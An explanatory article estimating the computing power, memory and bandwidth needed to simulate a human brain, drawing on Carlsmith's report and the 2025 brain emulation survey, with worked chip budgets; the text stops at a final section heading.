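# How much computing power and memory would it take to simulate a human brain?

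## What it means to simulate a brain, and the quantities involved

A brain simulation is a computer program that stores the state of many nerve cells as numbers and calculates how that state changes over time. Researchers have simulated the nervous systems of worms and flies, pieces of mouse and rat cortex and, with heavy simplification, networks that approach the human brain in size. Neuroscientists hope to learn from these simulations how perception and memory arise, and some clinicians would like to test treatments on them. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in how much computing power it would take to reproduce the brain. Because the brain is the only system known to do everything a person can do, that amount may indicate how much computing power a machine would need to do the same.

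A computer simulating a brain needs enough memory to store the brain's state and enough computing power to keep updating it. How much it needs depends on how many cells and connections there are and how active they are, and even more on what the simulation is meant to reproduce.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It has a main body, branching extensions (dendrites) that collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre (the axon) that carries the neuron's own signal away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to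 its many endings.

Each ending meets another cell at a synapse, across a narrow gap. An arriving spike lets calcium into the ending, which triggers the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the other cell, opening channels that slightly raise or lower its voltage. The expected size of that change is the strength, or "weight", of the synapse. Weights change, briefly or lastingly, with the history of activity in both cells. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and some of them underlie learning.

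A program that models this much has to store at least a voltage for every neuron and a weight for every synapse. Those numbers, together with anything else that determines what the network does next, make up its state. Other kinds of signalling may add a good deal to this state. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, lists chemicals that spread through the tissue and alter whole groups of cells, junctions through which neurons exchange current directly, and possible contributions from non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as neurons. Nobody yet knows how much of this signalling a model can safely leave out.

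### How many there are, and how often they fire

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. Until 2009, textbooks gave 100 billion, apparently without evidence. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes an informal survey of senior neuroscientists in which most believed the number but none could cite an original source for it. Her group then counted the neurons directly by turning each region of the brain into a uniform suspension and counting the cells in it, using a stain for a protein that marks neurons.

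Most of these neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 69 billion neurons for the cerebellum and 16 billion for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The rest of the brain has fewer than a billion. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but contains 19% of its neurons. A simulation that allocates the same amount of hardware to every neuron would therefore use about four fifths of it for the cerebellum.

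The popular figure of 86 billion neurons is also uncertain because it comes from only four brains, all male. From those four, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. The only other whole-brain count he could find, by Roberto Lent's group, used the same method on five elderly women and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, which might explain part of the gap, but brain weight and neuron count were not clearly related among those five. Lent's reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), defends the figure, notes that post-mortem tissue is difficult to work with, and recommends caution in using such numbers.

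A different technique gives some support to the 2009 result. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes counts made by sampling tissue under a microscope, and finds the 2009 figure for the brain without its cerebellum to be within the normal range. However, Herculano-Houzel notes that some earlier counts of the two main regions would add up to more than 120 billion. Counts also differ between individuals. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies of the cortex that each found variation of 100% or more between people. These differences matter little for hardware, because the plausible averages lie within a factor of about two of one another, while estimates of computing power differ by many powers of ten.

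Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are only a few hundred nanometres across, too small to see without an electron microscope, and brain tissue starts to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15 for the whole brain, or between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, and that tenfold range carries into any calculation that scales with the number of synapses. The most precise figure Zanichelli and colleagues report is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, but it covers only the neocortex, which accounts for nearly all of the cortex. Divided among 16 billion cortical neurons, that is roughly 10,000 each.

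A neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes it produces per second, is even harder to estimate, and the maximum is a poor guide to the average. Some human neurons can exceed 300 spikes a second in a laboratory dish. In living patients, electrodes in the cortex and hippocampus (a region important for memory) typically record baseline averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, with some cortical cells reaching 10 to 20 or more during a task.

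Even those baseline averages may be too high, because electrode recordings miss cells that stay quiet. Carlsmith cites an estimate that over 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. He gives most weight to evidence about how much energy spikes use. In a 2003 analysis, Peter Lennie estimated that neurons in the human cortex average 0.16 spikes a second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all tend to understate the energy used per spike. On Lennie's figures, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

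The recordings and the energy calculation conflict less than they seem to. If one neuron in ten fired four times a second and the rest almost never fired, an electrode that detected only the active neurons would measure about 4 spikes per second, while the true average would be about 0.4. Carlsmith estimates an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and AI Impacts, a research group he cites, estimates 0.1 to 2. The average could be as high as 10 only if the energy calculation were off by a factor of ten or more. Several older hardware estimates assumed 100, which now looks much too high.

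### Four resources of a computer

Estimates of the hardware needed to simulate a brain are usually given as a single number, in FLOP/s. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. Adding a synapse's weight to a neuron's voltage takes one FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 graphics processor costing around $10,000 could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with a budget of about $1 billion, could perform around 4 × 10^17.

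Working memory is the fast memory that a computer reads and writes while a program runs. It is measured in bytes, and a standard floating-point number takes four. Disks hold far more, but they are too slow for data that the program must change constantly. A single Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's most powerful graphics processors in 2025, has 288 gigabytes (288 billion bytes) of working memory.

Memory bandwidth is the rate, in bytes per second, at which data can move from memory to the processor. If a processor can perform 10^14 operations per second and each operation needs a new four-byte number from memory, memory must deliver 400 trillion bytes per second for the processor to run at full speed. If memory delivers only a tenth of that, the processor runs at a tenth of its rated FLOP/s.

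The last resource is the interconnect, the set of links that carry data between chips, which matters once a simulation is too large for a single chip. A large computer has thousands of chips, each with its own memory. When a simulated neuron on one chip sends a spike to a synapse on another, the message has to cross those links and arrive before the receiving neuron's update that depends on it.

A FLOP/s figure is therefore only part of a machine's specification. Carlsmith says his own figures assume an adequate supply of everything else. But Zanichelli and colleagues judge that, for brains of mammalian size, memory capacity and interconnect are now the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing.

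### Three different targets

People who ask how much computing a brain needs can mean quite different things, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from switching between these meanings.

One target is to match what a person can do. Carlsmith's examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour of reading its description and writing a competent review of a scientific paper within a week. The machine only has to produce the right outputs from its inputs. It need not work like a brain, be conscious, or be the same person as a particular human.

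The brain is still useful evidence here, but it is limited, as Carlsmith explains with an analogy. If you want to build a brick bridge over a river and the only existing bridge has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no clear answer until you say what you want to know. Carlsmith's best guess, around 10^15 FLOP/s, is an estimate of what is probably enough for human-level performance, given the right software, which may be very hard to write.

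A second target is a generic network of human size, with about the right number of neurons and synapses but with wiring drawn from statistical rules rather than copied from a particular person's brain. The human-scale simulations run so far are of this kind, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe them as feasibility tests. Researchers can't do better yet because no map of a whole human brain's synapses exists. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the whole, and when it was first released, human experts had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its neurons. A generic network can show how much computing power and memory a given model needs, though it may not be able to do anything a person can do.

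The most demanding target is to emulate a particular person's brain, with that person's own connections and synaptic strengths. For a given level of biological detail, this might take about as much computation as simulating a generic network with the same numbers of neurons and synapses. But it can require more memory. If a rule generated the generic network's wiring, a program can in principle reapply the rule whenever it needs a connection, whereas a particular person's synapses follow no short rule and have to be stored. The first obstacle is getting the data out of the brain.

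The word "emulate" has a specific meaning here. Following a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what goes on inside, and an emulation if it gets the outputs by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. (Plenty of people use the two words interchangeably, and in ordinary usage "simulation" covers both.)

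Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can produce new entries with the writer's style and opinions, which might well convince a reader. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not fix this, because the diary contains far too little information to distinguish the state of the writer's brain from the very many others that could have produced the same text.

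Good output is therefore not enough to make a model an emulation, and the computing resources needed to run the diary model don't indicate how much an emulation of the diarist would need. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, including the accuracy of its wiring, cell types and plasticity, but they treat faithfulness as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure against the biological original. A model could meet every requirement and still predict the real brain's behaviour badly.

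Most published estimates of the processing a human brain requires lie between about 10^12 and 10^30 operations a second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28 across various authors, and Carlsmith cites a 2018 talk in which the neuroscientist Henry Markram put a real-time molecular simulation at about 4 × 10^29. The simplest estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^17, and Carlsmith attributes this mainly to different assumptions about synapse numbers and firing rates. Most of the spread lies above that range and comes from disagreement about what a model should reproduce and how much biological detail it must include.

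## Why a running brain needs both memory and processing

How a neuron responds to a spike depends on its current state. Carlsmith gives typical values of about −70 millivolts for a neuron at rest and −55 for the threshold at which it fires. Suppose a spike reaches a synapse and raises the receiving neuron's voltage by 2 millivolts. The neuron fires if it was at −56 but not if it was at −65. To calculate the result, a program needs the neuron's present voltage and the weight of the synapse as well as the incoming spike. It then has to store the new voltage, because the next calculation starts from it.

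A simulation therefore runs in a loop. It reads the state, calculates the new state, writes it back, and passes on any spikes. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of this loop into four phases. In the update phase, each core (one of the many small processors on a chip) advances its own neurons by one time step and records which of them fired. In the collocate phase, the program packs the identities of those neurons into compact lists. In the communicate phase, it sends the lists to the cores that hold the matching synapses. In the deliver phase, each core looks up the synapses of every neuron on its list and adds their weights to the input totals stored for the receiving neurons.

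A spike takes time to cross from one neuron to the next, and the delay is set for each synapse. The program therefore adds the synapse's weight to a total for the time step when the spike is due to arrive. At any instant many spikes are in transit, and they are part of the simulation's state. A program that saved only voltages and weights would lose these spikes when it restarted.

Most of the work in simulating a brain is moving numbers around. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) reports that updating a simple neuron takes a handful of multiplications, which modern hardware does quickly, while passing on spikes requires slow reads and writes scattered across memory.

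Memory and processing can't replace each other in this loop. A disk holding every voltage and weight in a brain records a single instant, and a processor needs that record to compute the next one. Halving the processing power doubles the time it takes to compute a simulated second but doesn't change the result. If the memory has room for only half the synapses, the program has to leave the rest out (in which case it is simulating a different brain), fetch them repeatedly from slower storage, or recompute them each time.

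### The formulas

Three quantities set the size of the machine: how much it must store, how many operations it must do each second, and how many bytes it must move each second. The storage is the same however the program schedules its updates:

Memory = synapses × bytes per synapse + neurons × bytes per neuron

Synapses usually take up most of the memory, because there are at least a thousand of them for every neuron. Four bytes per synapse is a convenient assumption that some real systems use, though a human synapse may well need more. *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019) describes a chip that stores each synapse in 32 bits: 16 for the weight, 8 to identify the target neuron, 4 for the delay, 1 to mark the synapse as excitatory or inhibitory, and 3 spare.

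The other two quantities depend on when the program does its updates. A clock-driven simulation goes through everything at each time step:

Operations per second = (synapses × operations per synapse + neurons × operations per neuron) ÷ time step

Bytes moved per second = memory ÷ time step

An event-driven simulation does work only when a spike reaches a synapse:

Operations per second = synapses × firing rate × operations per synaptic event

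Bytes moved per second = synapses × firing rate × bytes per synaptic event

The event-driven count is close to the minimum for any method. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation methods, describes a network of N neurons that each fire F times a second and have p synapses. This produces N × F × p synaptic events a second, and a program that handles every event must do at least one operation for each. The byte counts above cover only reading. Writing changed values back increases them, up to double if the program writes back everything it reads.

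If an update takes the same amount of computation under both methods, the clock-driven total for synapses is larger by a factor of 1 ÷ (firing rate × time step). Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.1 milliseconds as the typical step. With that step, a clock-driven program updates each synapse 10,000 times for every spike that arrives there at a firing rate of one spike a second, and 1,000 times at 10 spikes a second.

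One reason to use a clock is that the event-driven method needs a way to calculate a neuron's later state without computing the steps in between. In the simplest neuron models, the voltage decays exponentially between inputs, so one calculation gives its value at any later moment. Models that follow individual ion channels, such as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, have no such formula, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that they are difficult to adapt to the event-driven method. Managing events also takes computation. Each spike triggers updates in thousands of other neurons, and *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* notes that this overhead can outweigh the computation saved by not using a clock.

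Direct electrical junctions between neurons are another difficulty, because current flows through them all the time. One expert told Carlsmith that a program could treat each one as a connection that updates at every time step. With 1-millisecond steps and one spike a second, a junction would update about a thousand times as often as a chemical synapse, so junctions would dominate the total number of updates unless they were about a thousand times rarer.

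Many simulators use a mixture, updating neurons at every tick but reading a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Schöfmann and colleagues do this, as does the 2019 chip with 32-bit synapses. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, so updating every neuron at each tick still keeps most of the saving.

### A worked chip budget

Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses, the low end of the usual range, and each neuron spikes once a second on average. Suppose also that simulating it takes 4 bytes of memory for each synapse and 10 FLOP for each synaptic event or clock-driven synapse update, and that each chip has 80 gigabytes of working memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second and a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. These chip figures are roughly those of a data-centre graphics processor of the early 2020s.

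The synapses take up 4 × 10^14 bytes, or 400 terabytes, so storing them requires 5,000 chips. An event-driven simulation processes 10^14 synaptic events a second. This requires 4 × 10^14 bytes a second of memory traffic, which 120 chips can supply, and 10^15 FLOP/s of arithmetic, which one chip can supply at full capacity. A clock-driven simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps multiplies the traffic and the arithmetic by 10,000.

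| Chips needed to run in real time | Event-driven | Clock-driven, 0.1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| To hold the state | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| To move the data | 120 | 1.2 million |
| To do the arithmetic | 1 | 10,000 |

Every chip provides all three resources, so the number of chips a machine needs is the largest figure in its column, not the sum. An estimate based on FLOP/s alone would give one chip for the event-driven simulation, which actually needs 5,000. Running in real time, those 5,000 chips would use about 0.02% of their arithmetic capacity. In principle, they have enough bandwidth to run the simulation about 40 times faster than real time.

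The clock-driven column looks worse, but the imbalance is similar. Arithmetic needs 10,000 chips and memory traffic needs over a hundred times as many.

The pattern holds on other hardware. Carlsmith's V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s and has about 30 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 10^12 bytes a second. The event-driven budget would require about 13,000 V100s to hold the state, 400 to handle the traffic and 10 to do the arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 1,400 of them would hold the state.

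Supercomputers' processing speed has grown much faster than their memory. In 2004, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and a speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The event-driven budget calls for 40 times that memory and 24 times that speed. El Capitan, an American machine of the 2020s, has 5.4 petabytes and runs at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 13 times the memory and over 1,700 times the speed in that budget. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips.

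### What perfect efficiency hides

All these sums assume that every chip runs at its rated speed and that synapses are the only cost. Neither is true.

If the program updates 86 billion neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, reading a single 4-byte voltage for each uses the memory bandwidth of about 1,000 chips, and writing the voltages back raises that to 2,000, compared with 120 for the synapses. This may not matter much in practice, because with the brain spread over 5,000 chips, each chip holds only 69 megabytes of voltages, and some or all of that may fit in the small, very fast memory on the processor itself. A model with ten changing numbers per neuron would be harder to fit.

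Synapse reads are also less efficient than the budget assumes. A chip reaches its rated bandwidth when it reads long, continuous stretches of data. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), a study of the widely used simulator NEST, instead describes spike delivery as frequent access to essentially random memory locations. Processors usually fetch memory in fixed blocks, often of 64 bytes. If reading each 4-byte synapse means fetching a whole 64-byte block, handling the traffic takes about 1,900 chips instead of 120.

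More detailed synapse models move more data even when everything goes well. *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (2019) counts the numbers that one such model reads and writes for each synaptic event and arrives at 220 bytes in the best case. At 10^14 events a second, that would take about 6,600 chips, more than the 5,000 that hold the state in the simple version. (A model like this also has more state to hold.)

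The links between chips must also carry spikes. A neuron in this example has about 1,160 synapses. If the receiving neurons were scattered at random over 5,000 chips, each spike would have to reach about 1,040 chips, most of which would hold only one of those synapses. If each message uses 5 bytes to identify the sending neuron, the traffic comes to about 4.5 × 10^14 bytes a second, slightly more than the synapse data itself. Much of a real brain's wiring is local, so a layout that keeps neighboring neurons together would cut this traffic considerably. Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Michael Andregg, who founded an optical-computing company, puts networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. At that price, the random layout needs about $36 million of equipment, with no allowance for bursts of activity.

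Memory can determine how large a machine must be, even for a small network. Schöfmann and colleagues simulated a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on processors that keep all their data in fast memory beside each core. The model needed at least four of these processors to fit in memory. It ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four processors, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time, so doubling the number of processors mainly added capacity the model didn't need. This may not hold for neuron models that require much more arithmetic.

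### Why language models have it easier

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, also has a large set of weights that the chip has to read from memory. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a standard design uses every weight for every token. With a single user, the chip does only one multiplication and one addition for each weight it reads. If each weight takes 2 bytes, that is one FLOP per byte. The chip in the worked example can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

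Companies get around this by serving many users at once. The chip applies each weight it reads to the next token of 300 conversations, so it does 300 times as much useful work with the same memory traffic for the weights. This works because all the conversations use the same weights, which don't change as the conversations go on. Each conversation also needs some memory of its own, which limits how many the chip can handle together.

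Copies of a simulated brain could share much of their data in the same way if their weights were frozen. One set of synapses would take 400 terabytes, and each copy would add only its own voltages and spikes in transit. At a generous 100 bytes per neuron, each copy would need another 8.6 terabytes, or about 2% extra. A clock-driven machine could also read each synapse once for all the copies. By the figures above, about 120 copies could share the memory traffic of one before arithmetic became the limit.

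Event-driven copies would save memory but would not reduce memory traffic much. A neuron that spikes once a second fires in only one of every 10,000 time steps. Two copies will seldom need the same synapse at the same moment unless their experiences are nearly identical, so the chip will usually have to read it separately for each.

Learning removes most of the benefit. Once a copy has had its own experiences, its synapse strengths differ from those of other copies, and a program that overwrote a shared value would change every other copy's memories. Even without lasting learning, many synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after use. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a common model in which each synapse has a supply of resources that runs down with activity and then recovers. The program also has to store the level of that supply for each synapse in each copy. A thousand fully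 separate copies would need 400 petabytes, or 5 million of the 80-gigabyte chips.

One compromise is to keep a single shared set of weights and store only the changes for each copy. This works well while few synapses have changed, but less well as the copies learn. Without storing those changes, the copies can't learn. Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware estimates leave out long-term plasticity, and they point out that emulations built that way couldn't form new memories. A language model that adjusted its weights separately for each user would have the same problem.

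### Trading memory for time

One apparent exception to the need for large working memory is to keep the state on disk and accept a slow simulation. This works in principle, since the outcome of each step doesn't depend on how long the step takes. A disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second needs 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, to read 400 terabytes once. An event-driven simulation with neurons firing once a second reads each synapse about once per simulated second, so it would run around 40,000 times slower than real time, even if the disk could read the synapses in order and never had to write any back. A clock-driven simulation would read the whole state 10,000 times per simulated second, which would take nearly 13 years.

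A thousand disks working in parallel would cut the event-driven slowdown to a factor of 40, which might be fine for a researcher studying a few seconds of activity but would be too slow for holding a conversation. It would also make learning hard to study, because, as Schöfmann and colleagues note, lasting plasticity plays out over hours or days of brain time. With one disk, a simulated day would take about 110 years. Fast memory is therefore needed to get results at a useful speed. Someone willing to wait indefinitely could do without it but would still need to store the state somewhere.

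Another option, open to generic networks, is to store no connections at all and regenerate them from a formula. According to Carlsmith, Eugene Izhikevich did this in a simulation whose weights would have needed 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. An event-driven program would need to regenerate only the connections of neurons that fire, which makes the exchange look very favourable. Suppose it takes 50 operations to regenerate one connection. At 10^14 synaptic events a second, that is 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or the arithmetic of five chips, and it removes the need to hold 400 terabytes. At 100 bytes per neuron, what remains would fit on about 110 chips. (Those 110 chips might not reach real time, because just reading the neuron voltages at every step would need the bandwidth of about 1,000, unless the voltages stayed in on-chip memory.)

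This is an exception to the budget above, but only for generic networks whose synapses never change, because a formula returns the original weight every time. Once the network learns, the program has to store the changes, and after enough learning it is storing most of the synapses again.

Look-up tables do the opposite, using more memory to save calculation. Small tables are common. Programs that simulate ion channels, for example, often look up values of an exponential function instead of calculating them each time. Schöfmann and colleagues' program takes about 130 seconds to build a table that each core uses to find the synapses of any neuron that fires. The program can then save the table and load it for later runs.

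In the extreme case, a table would list the brain's response to every possible input, and running the brain would require almost no calculation. Carlsmith excludes this from his estimates as an unrealistic abundance of memory. The optic nerve has about a million fibres from the retina. If each one either fires or stays silent in a given millisecond, one eye can send any of 2^1,000,000 patterns in that millisecond. That number has over 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The right response also depends on everything the brain has experienced before, so the table would need a separate entry for every possible history, and someone would have to work out all the entries in advance.

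## Counting operations from neurons and synapses

One way to estimate the processing a brain needs is to count its signalling events and assign a number of FLOPs to each. Several researchers have done this since the 1980s, usually by multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, gives a more detailed version and calls it the mechanistic method.

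His first step is to decide what to leave out. Simulating all the chemistry inside a neuron would take an enormous amount of computation. But Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell matters to what the brain can do only if it affects the signals that cell sends to others. A model that gets those signals right can therefore summarise or ignore the rest. This gives a total with three parts:

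Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard neuron signalling covers what happens at a synapse when a spike arrives, and how the receiving neuron then "decides" whether to fire.

### The cost of a spike

Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second per neuron, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second.

His low-end estimate is one FLOP per event. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program only needs to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, with no multiplication. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, but the number they multiply by the weight is more like a firing rate. A real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so the equivalent number of operations per spike is probably below two.

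A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough for these additions. He cites one study that finds a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and another source that suggests 6 or 7 bits of resolution for quantities like a neuron's voltage.

Real synapses are more complicated than this. Whether a spike releases any neurotransmitter depends partly on chance. Carlsmith expects that drawing a random number from a simple distribution would take little computation, although the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it is an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complex ways. The effect of a spike also builds up and fades as channels open and close, which can change when the receiving neuron fires. In a 2010 estimate, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this. Carlsmith's high-end figure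 is 100 FLOP per event, which covers Sarpeshkar's estimate and leaves some room for other complications. Simulating synaptic transmission would then take between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

Sarpeshkar estimates 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he considers a lower bound. He multiplies 240 trillion synapses by 5 spikes a second and about 50 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse, including 10 for learning. If neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second, the same calculation gives about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Much of the gap between his figure and lower ones therefore comes from different assumptions about how often neurons fire.

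### The cost of a neuron

The neurons' own calculations matter even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In this budget, a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, which happens once every one to ten seconds. Programs typically update each neuron at least 1,000 times a second, or 1,000 to 10,000 times per spike, which roughly cancels out the difference in numbers.

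The number of operations per update depends on the neuron model. Carlsmith relies on a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, and Zanichelli and colleagues combine it with a 2014 study by Skocik and Long, which gives wider ranges.

| Neuron model | What it tracks | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Voltage | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
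| Izhikevich | Voltage and a recovery variable | 13 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | Voltage and the state of several ion channels | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10^17 |

The Izhikevich model takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or 13,000 FLOP/s, and multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives the total. The Hodgkin–Huxley figure is based on 120 FLOP per 0.1-millisecond step, which assumes that calculating an exponential takes ten operations.

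Izhikevich argued against using the integrate-and-fire model at all, because it can't reproduce some basic behaviours of cortical neurons, such as firing more slowly as a steady input continues. His own model can reproduce them with a similar amount of computation. However, Zanichelli and colleagues note that the Izhikevich model's behaviour can change with the size of the time step, and that running it more accurately can take hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond. At 1,000, it would need nearly as much computation as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, so how much it saves depends on how accurate the results need to be.

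The choice of time step can raise or lower the totals. One study Carlsmith cites found that networks of integrate-and-fire neurons needed very small steps, perhaps 0.001 milliseconds, to synchronise correctly. Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1-millisecond steps in simulations that can recognise handwritten numbers. A simulation may not need to compute a firing decision at every step. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculating all the spikes it would have produced. Sarpeshkar goes further and counts 1,200 FLOP only when a neuron fires. At one spike a second, that comes to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, a thousandth of the Hodgkin–Huxley figure in the table.

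All three models in the table treat the neuron as a single point, but dendrites can also transform signals before they reach the cell body. Dario Amodei, then another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, argued that this needn't add much computation. Suppose each addition takes 1 FLOP and each nonlinear operation (a calculation whose output isn't simply proportional to its input) takes 10. A point neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear operation uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs go first to ten dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, the total is 1,120 FLOP. A branching tree can't have more nonlinear operations than inputs, so the increase is at most about elevenfold.

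This argument depends on the program processing every input at every step. If it processes only the spikes that arrive, 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second require about one addition per millisecond. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond would then take far more computation than processing the synapses. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and considers dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

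His range for those decisions is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, or 100 to 1 million per neuron. The low end allows each neuron one very simple operation every 10 milliseconds. The high end is enough to run a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, which he thinks is more than the brain's tasks require.

### Learning and other signals

Researchers don't agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looks at how much computation some candidate rules would need. Simple Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the cells on both sides, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. He settles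 on 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, the same range as for transmission.

Energy use gives weak support for this. On Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, so if computation were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the total. That assumption is doubtful, because a process that uses hardly any energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

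Carlsmith also argues that lasting changes to synapses are slow and fairly rare, so a program could use many operations on each one without adding much to the total. This seems right for the growth of new synapses but less convincing for changes in synaptic strength, since the program may need to update the variables that lead to a change much more often than the change occurs. Some plasticity depends on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. If a program had to update every synapse every millisecond, each FLOP per update would add 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith names learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

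He adds nothing for the remaining kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue and signals from non-neuronal cells. He thinks some of them matter to what the brain can do but none would add much to the total, because each is slower, less precisely targeted, no more common, or less clearly involved in the brain's tasks than the signalling already counted. For example, a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a type of signalling molecule.

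### The total and Carlsmith's confidence in it

Synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning each require 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Together they require 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to the nearest power of ten, leaving the range at 10^13 to 10^17.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. His median estimate for running one specific type of brain model is also about 10^15 FLOP/s. These probabilities are his own judgments, not the output of a statistical analysis. His background is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

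Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), lists reasons why the range might be wrong. It could be too low if synapses need updating at every time step, or if neurons are as hard to imitate as one study of a cortical cell suggests. In that study, an artificial network needed about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the output of a detailed model of a single neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would require around 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The range could be too high if neurons are so noisy and redundant that a program needn't model them individually, or if evolution was stuck with an inefficient design. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more compelling, but notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

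All these figures assume ample memory and bandwidth. The event-driven simulation in the worked chip budget needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central figure, but most of its 5,000 chips were needed only to store the synapses.

### Which assumptions matter most

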